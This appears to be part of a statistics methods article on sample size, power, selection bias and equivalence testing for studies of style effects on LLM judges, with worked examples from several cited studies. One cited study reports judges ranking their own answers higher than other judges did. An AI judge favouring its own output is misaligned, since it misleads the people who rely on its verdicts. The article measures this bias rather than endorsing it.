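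The 52 effects that Arcuschin and colleagues report all passed a much stricter test than the usual 5% level, so all of their 95% confidence intervals should exclude zero. Arcuschin and colleagues report that 35 (67%) do, and treat this as confirmation.

The discrepancy comes from using the Agresti–Caffo interval formula, which is for two independent samples. The formula ignores the pairing, so the intervals are too wide.

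Readers can calculate a correct interval from the p-value. For formal tone and Gemma 3 27B, the effect is 4.4 points and the p-value is 7.89 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to 5.77 standard errors. The standard error is therefore 4.4/5.77, or 0.76 points, and the 95% interval is about 2.9 to 5.9. The published interval, 1.4 to 7.3, is about twice as wide. The same figures imply about 129 flips among 1,490 applications, roughly 97 in favor of the formal version and 32 against it.

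### Why the selected effects are too large

Estimates that pass a strict significance threshold tend to be too large. Suppose an edit truly shifts verdicts by 2 points and the standard error is 0.9 points. With a corrected threshold of 0.001, the observed shift has to reach about 3 points to be significant. Only about one study in seven would get a significant result, and the average estimated shift in those studies would be 3.4 points. A true effect of 5 points would nearly always pass, so its estimate would be almost unaffected.

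Arcuschin and colleagues use strict thresholds that suppress borderline results, which makes the average size of the remaining effects too high. Early stopping adds to this, because a test is more likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because of the thresholds, but that argument applies to the number of effects they found, which may well be a lower bound. The exaggeration in size is probably modest for formal tone and Gemma 3 27B. The estimated shift had to reach roughly 3.1 to 3.6 points for that test to stop when it did, and it was 4.4.

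In a separate check, the researchers generated new versions for nine features of job applications and measured each three times with Gemma 3 12B, without stopping early. Four of the features had been significant in the main study, all in models other than Gemma 3 12B, and five had not been significant. The average effect was 1.6 points for the four and 2.0 for the other five, so a feature's significance in one model was a poor guide to its effect on another. Because the models differed, the check isn't a clean test of overestimation.

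The simplest remedy is to test the selected edits again on new items and report only the new estimates. If there is no budget for a second round, partial pooling is an alternative. Publishing every result also helps, because readers can compare the selected effects with the rest. Lukassen and colleagues did this, giving the excess and its interval for every judge in all twelve tests.

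## How many items a small effect requires

Halving an effect quadruples the number of items needed to detect it, so detecting a 1-point shift takes 25 times as many items as detecting a 5-point shift. A short calculation before the study shows whether the budget covers enough items to detect the smallest effect that would matter.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose a style edit truly shifts a judge's verdicts by *d*. The study's estimate will vary around *d*, and it is significant at the 5% level if it lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If *d* were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short half the time. For 80% power, *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean only 20% of the time. So *d* must be at least 2.80 standard errors.

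The standard error is √(*V*/*n*), where *V* is the variance of the difference between the styled and the plain verdict on an item. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*d*² = 7.85 × *V*/*d*²

The variance has two sources:

*V* = variance of true shifts across items + (run variance of both versions)/(runs per version)

The true shift on an item is the change in the judge's chance of picking the targeted answer. In the 400-item example, the squared true shifts averaged 0.065. Subtracting the square of the average shift, 0.05², gives a variance of 0.0625 across items. The run variances of the two versions add up to their average repeat disagreement, 0.055. With one run of each version, *V* is the sum of these two figures, 0.1175, and detecting a 5-point shift takes about 370 items.

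| Net shift to detect | Items, one run per version | Items, five runs per version | Items, one run, corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 370 | 230 | 700 |
| 3 points | 1,020 | 640 | 1,950 |
| 2 points | 2,300 | 1,440 | 4,400 |
| 1 point | 9,200 | 5,800 | 17,600 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which raises 1.96 to 3.02 and multiplies the number of items by about 1.9. Raising power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires 1.34 times as many items.

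A researcher who plans only one run per version doesn't need to separate the two sources of variance, because *V* then equals the flip rate minus *d*². A small pilot can estimate the flip rate, but only roughly. If 12 of 100 pilot items flip, the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, and detecting a 5-point shift could require from 210 to 610 items. Planning for the higher number is safer.

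Testing whether an instruction reduces the effect of style takes many more items than testing whether style matters. Suppose style shifts a judge's verdicts by 5 points, and telling the judge to ignore rhetoric halves that shift. The study must then detect a 2.5-point difference between the two shifts. Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of items, and the noise in the second shift doubles that number, so the study needs about 2,950 items instead of 370. It needs fewer if the same items tend to sway the judge with and without the instruction.

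### More items or more runs

Running each version five times instead of once reduces the number of items needed for a 5-point shift from 370 to 230, but raises the number of verdicts from about 740 to 2,300. Adding items would always be better than adding runs if verdicts were the only cost, but someone also has to find each item, edit it and check that the content survived. In this example, a second run of each version saves money once preparing an item costs more than about 4.5 verdicts. Messing's 50,760 verdicts cost about $12, so any item that a person checks by hand costs far more than 4.5 verdicts. More runs can't replace items entirely, because a 5-point shift requires about 200 items even with unlimited runs.

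Miller derived the general formula for two models that answer the same questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference falls from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points when each model answers ten times instead of once. Another example puts the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference at 969. (Both use a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, and 727 questions.)

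Miller assumed that most of the variance in the first example came from randomness between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two sources on more than 100,000 pairs of models. Run noise was usually larger than item noise, so averaging several answers per question often makes a test much more sensitive. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two typical models that each solve about half:

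| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer each | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing and averaging each reduce the standard error somewhat, but together they reduce it by a factor of three or more. The last column shows the smallest difference that reaches significance. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large.

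In another example, Wang used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two models in training that had started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Temperature also affects the balance between run noise and item noise. On a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This supports Miller's argument that lowering the temperature can turn run noise into item noise without reducing the total.

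Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so they may not apply to judges. The earlier study of reworded safety policies suggests that judges differ a great deal in how much of their flipping is run noise. Dividing repeat disagreement by the flip rate gives a share of roughly 86% for GPT-5.4-mini and 16% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated runs would greatly reduce the number of items needed for GPT-5.4-mini but would barely change it for Claude Haiku 4.5.

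A pilot can measure run noise by repeating the prompts, and should calculate it from the disagreements between runs on each item. Some researchers instead estimate it from how much the total score varies between runs. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times as high as that of the estimate from individual questions.

### Several variants of one item

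Researchers often stretch a small set of questions by writing several variants of each, which makes the data clustered. If a question has *m* variants and the correlation between their shifts is *r*, the variance of the estimate is larger than for independent items by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With six variants per question and a correlation of 0.4 between them, the design effect is 3, so the six variants count as two independent items. A study that would need 370 independent items therefore needs about 1,110 variants, six from each of 185 questions. Even with unlimited variants per question, it would need about 150 questions.

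*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares models trained on harmful advice with models trained on correct advice, using questions with six paraphrases each. The design effect rose with the size of the change in behavior, from 0.9 for a change of about 1 point to 3.0 for a change of 43 points. Clustering may therefore be mild for small style effects, but a pilot with a weak edit can't be used to estimate the clustering for a strong edit.

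Ignoring clusters is most dangerous when there are few questions. The same study calculates that telling a misbehavior rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A well-known test it gives as an example has only eight questions, so even thousands of replies are still a sample of eight. Miller's sample-size formula allows for clusters by replacing each variance with a cluster-adjusted one, estimated from a pilot that includes whole clusters. On the reading test where clustering tripled the standard error, reaching a given precision would take about nine times as many questions as the simple formula suggests.

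### Power by simulation

For a design with several judges, unequal numbers of variants or missing verdicts, simulation is often easier than a formula:

1. Choose a net shift and, from pilot data, a variance for each random effect.
2. Generate artificial verdicts for the planned number of judges, items and runs.
3. Fit the planned statistical model and record whether the interval for the net shift excludes zero.
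4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The share of intervals that exclude zero is the power.

Running the simulation again with a net shift of zero checks the false positive rate, which should be about 5%. The simulation also shows how often the model fails to converge, while the researcher can still change the design. In the earlier example with four judges and 400 items, the power to detect a 5-point shift in judges in general is only about 40%, and adding items hardly raises it.

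### What a finished study could have detected

The same reasoning gives the minimum detectable effect of a finished study, which is 2.8 times its standard error. For the 400-item example, it is 4.8 points. This is about 0.7 times the full width of the 95% interval, so readers can calculate it for any study that publishes one. In the detective-story study, the pooled interval was 11.3 points wide, so the smallest detectable shift was about 8 points. The interval for verbosity alone was 23.1 points wide, so the smallest detectable shift was about 16.5 points. To detect an 8.6-point effect of verbosity reliably, the researchers would have needed almost four times as many readers of those debates.

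*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a power calculation for one effect doesn't cover others. Eight language models each answered 620 medical questions from clinicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. The researchers calculated that 119 paired observations would give 90% power to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which they call small to medium. They concluded that 620 questions, and 200 simulated consultations in a second experiment, were more than enough.

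This was true for the main result. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, with an interval from 1.18 to 1.26. But Ansari and colleagues also drew conclusions about much smaller effects:

- Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced self-preference by 0.094 positions on average. The change was clear for the eight judges together, but after correction for multiple tests only Claude Opus 5 showed a significant change of its own. For one of the Qwen models, the interval runs from −0.109 to +0.153, so the test could detect only a change of about 0.19 positions, twice the average. Its non-significant result can't show that it reacted less than the other judges.
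- Self-preference didn't vary significantly with medical specialty (p = 0.19). The 620 questions cover 30 specialties, or about 21 questions each. A comparison of two specialties of that size would detect a difference of about 0.4 positions, a third of the main effect.
- It didn't vary significantly with the length of the consultation either (p = 0.17). The published figures imply that a comparison of two lengths could detect a difference of about 0.13 positions. The largest observed difference was 0.09, between four and six turns.

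The power calculation also covered two secondary measures, an average score and a win rate. It did not cover the ranking measure on which all these results are based.

Stating effect sizes in standard deviations can make a study look more sensitive than it is. In the 400-item example, 0.30 standard deviations corresponds to a net shift of about 10 points. A 2-point shift is 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting it with 90% power would take about 3,100 items, compared with 119 for the 10-point shift.

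### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a judge ignores style. Suppose a study of 400 items estimates a net shift of 1 point with a standard error of 1.7. The 95% interval runs from −2.4 to +4.4 points, so the true shift could be zero or large enough to matter.

An *equivalence test* checks whether the shift is smaller than a margin the researcher chose in advance. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for whether the shift is below the upper margin and one for whether it is above the lower margin. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. Here that interval runs from −1.8 to +3.8 points, so the researcher can claim that the shift is smaller than 5 points but not smaller than 3.

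If the true shift is zero, the number of items for 80% power is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *V*/margin² = 8.56 × *V*/margin²

With the variance from the 400-item example, this comes to about 400 items for a 5-point margin, 2,500 for a 2-point margin and 10,000 for a 1-point margin. The required number of items rises quickly if style does have a small effect. With a 5-point margin, a true shift of 2 points requires about 800 items and a shift of 3 points about 1,800, because the shift leaves the interval less room inside the margin.

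Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift, so a claim that a judge is insensitive to style also needs an upper limit on how far verdicts on individual items moved.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether cheaper ways of running a language model make its answers worse, with Claude Sonnet 5 rating the answers from 1 to 7. Before collecting the data, Kaplan chose a margin of 0.3 points as the smallest difference of practical interest. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.84, so 220 prompts gave a 95% interval of ±0.11. Kaplan estimated that ±0.2 would take 70 prompts and ±0.05 about 1,100. A study of style might need fewer items because it judges fixed texts, whereas Kaplan's model wrote a new answer each time and the judge's own inconsistency made up only 8% of the variance.

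An effect can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test, as one of Kaplan's controls shows. The control was a method that in theory leaves the quality of the answers unchanged. On one model, the measured difference was −0.14 points, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01, which excludes zero but lies within the 0.3-point margin.

### Margins taken from an earlier study

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, report both minimum detectable effects and equivalence tests. They gave five language models job applications, loan applications and medical cases that differed only in the applicant's name, to see whether names that signal race affected the results. An earlier study of charitable aid had found effects of 0.090 points on a rating scale and 0.067 positions in a ranking, and Vohra and Ravikiran used these figures as their margins. For comparisons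 of Black and White applicants in hiring, they report:

| Outcome | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Margin | Largest effect the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points) | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Ranking, original data (positions) | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| Ranking, with extra data (positions) | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The last column gives the end of the 90% interval farther from zero, so an equivalence test succeeds when it is below the margin. The original ranking data could not have shown whether the effect was within the margin, because the smallest effect they could reliably detect was almost four times the margin.

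The rating result passes the test, but it doesn't show that names had no effect. Applications with Black-signaling names scored 0.047 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092, which just excludes zero before correction for multiple tests. Testing against a margin taken from a published effect can show that the new effect is smaller than the published one, but not that it is too small to matter.

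Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the extra ranking data after seeing the first estimate. This gave them a second chance to show equivalence, so the true error rate of that claim is somewhat above 5%. The table also overstates how much the extra data helped. Five times as much data should shrink the standard error by a factor of 2.2, but the table shows a factor of 3.3 because the two ranking rows come from different statistical models. With the same model for both, the original data could already detect an effect of about 0.16 positions.

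They also planted disparities in the triage rankings to check whether their method would find them. It recovered planted effects of 0.25 and 0.50 as 0.19 and 0.48. For planted effects of 0.05 and 0.10, the estimates were 0.03 and 0.08, but both intervals included zero. A researcher can do the same for style by changing a known share of verdicts to favor the styled answers and running the full analysis.

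*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also by Kaplan, uses reference margins of 5 percentage points and 0.3 rating points, but didn't fix either in advance. It therefore gives, for each 90% interval, the smallest range around zero that contains it, so readers can apply their own margins. For one model, trained on 75% harmful advice, that range was ±2.9 points. For another, trained only on correct advice, it was ±8.6 points, so a drift of more than 5 points remained possible.

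Even the narrow range applied only to the setup Kaplan tested. The first model had been reasoning before it answered, and when Kaplan switched that off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than the comparison model's. Similarly, a judge that passes an equivalence test with one prompt may fail it with another.

The drift study also found that results for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another. This variation affects every item in a batch at once, so it doesn't widen the confidence interval, and adding items doesn't reduce it. If a study of style ran all the plain versions on one server and all the styled ones on another, the server difference alone could use up more than half of a 5-point margin.

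### When there are fewer than 100 items

When few verdicts flip, researchers need the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats the direction of each flip as a coin toss. If *k* verdicts flip, all in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^*k*. Five flips give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a study with fewer than six flips cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however many items it has.

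Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) encountered this limit in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* when they compared eleven models on 98 questions about Mexican financial regulation. The models could consult passages that contained the answers, and the reference model and six others got every question right. The weakest model got 95 right, so it differed from the reference model on only three questions, all in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.25.

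Hu and colleagues stress that 6.1% (six of 98) isn't a minimum detectable effect. If one model truly failed 6.1% of such questions and the other none, a sample of 98 would contain six or more failures only a little over half the time. The true difference would have to be about 8 percentage points for 80% power.

They also found that their equivalence test was uninformative for two perfect models. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the observed items. If every observed difference is zero, every new sample gives zero too, so the interval has no width and fits inside any margin. The same problem would arise in a small study of style if the judge's verdicts never flipped.

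Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies with 15 to 100 items to find better methods. For paired yes-or-no outcomes, none of the bootstrap intervals contained the true value as often as they should, even with 100 items. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval instead, which adds one imaginary flip in each direction and two items to the total, then applies the usual formula for paired data. For 98 items with no flips, the 90% interval is about ±2.3 points. The models with perfect scores in the regulation study therefore pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, provided the questions are independent.

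For p-values, Arawjo recommends the *mid-p* version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Under this test, five flips are enough for significance if all go in the same direction. Suppose 30 items produce five flips toward the styled answer and none away from it. The exact p-value is 0.0625, and the mid-p value is 0.031. The Bonett–Price interval runs from about 0.4 to 31 percentage points, so style probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

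Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. It also uses human ratings to correct LLM judges' scores, because researchers often use such judges in place of people. A study of how style affects the judge itself doesn't need that correction.

Better methods estimate uncertainty more accurately, but they can't make a small study sensitive to small effects. With the variance from the 400-item example, the minimum detectable effect is about 17.5 points for 30 items and 9.6 points for 100.
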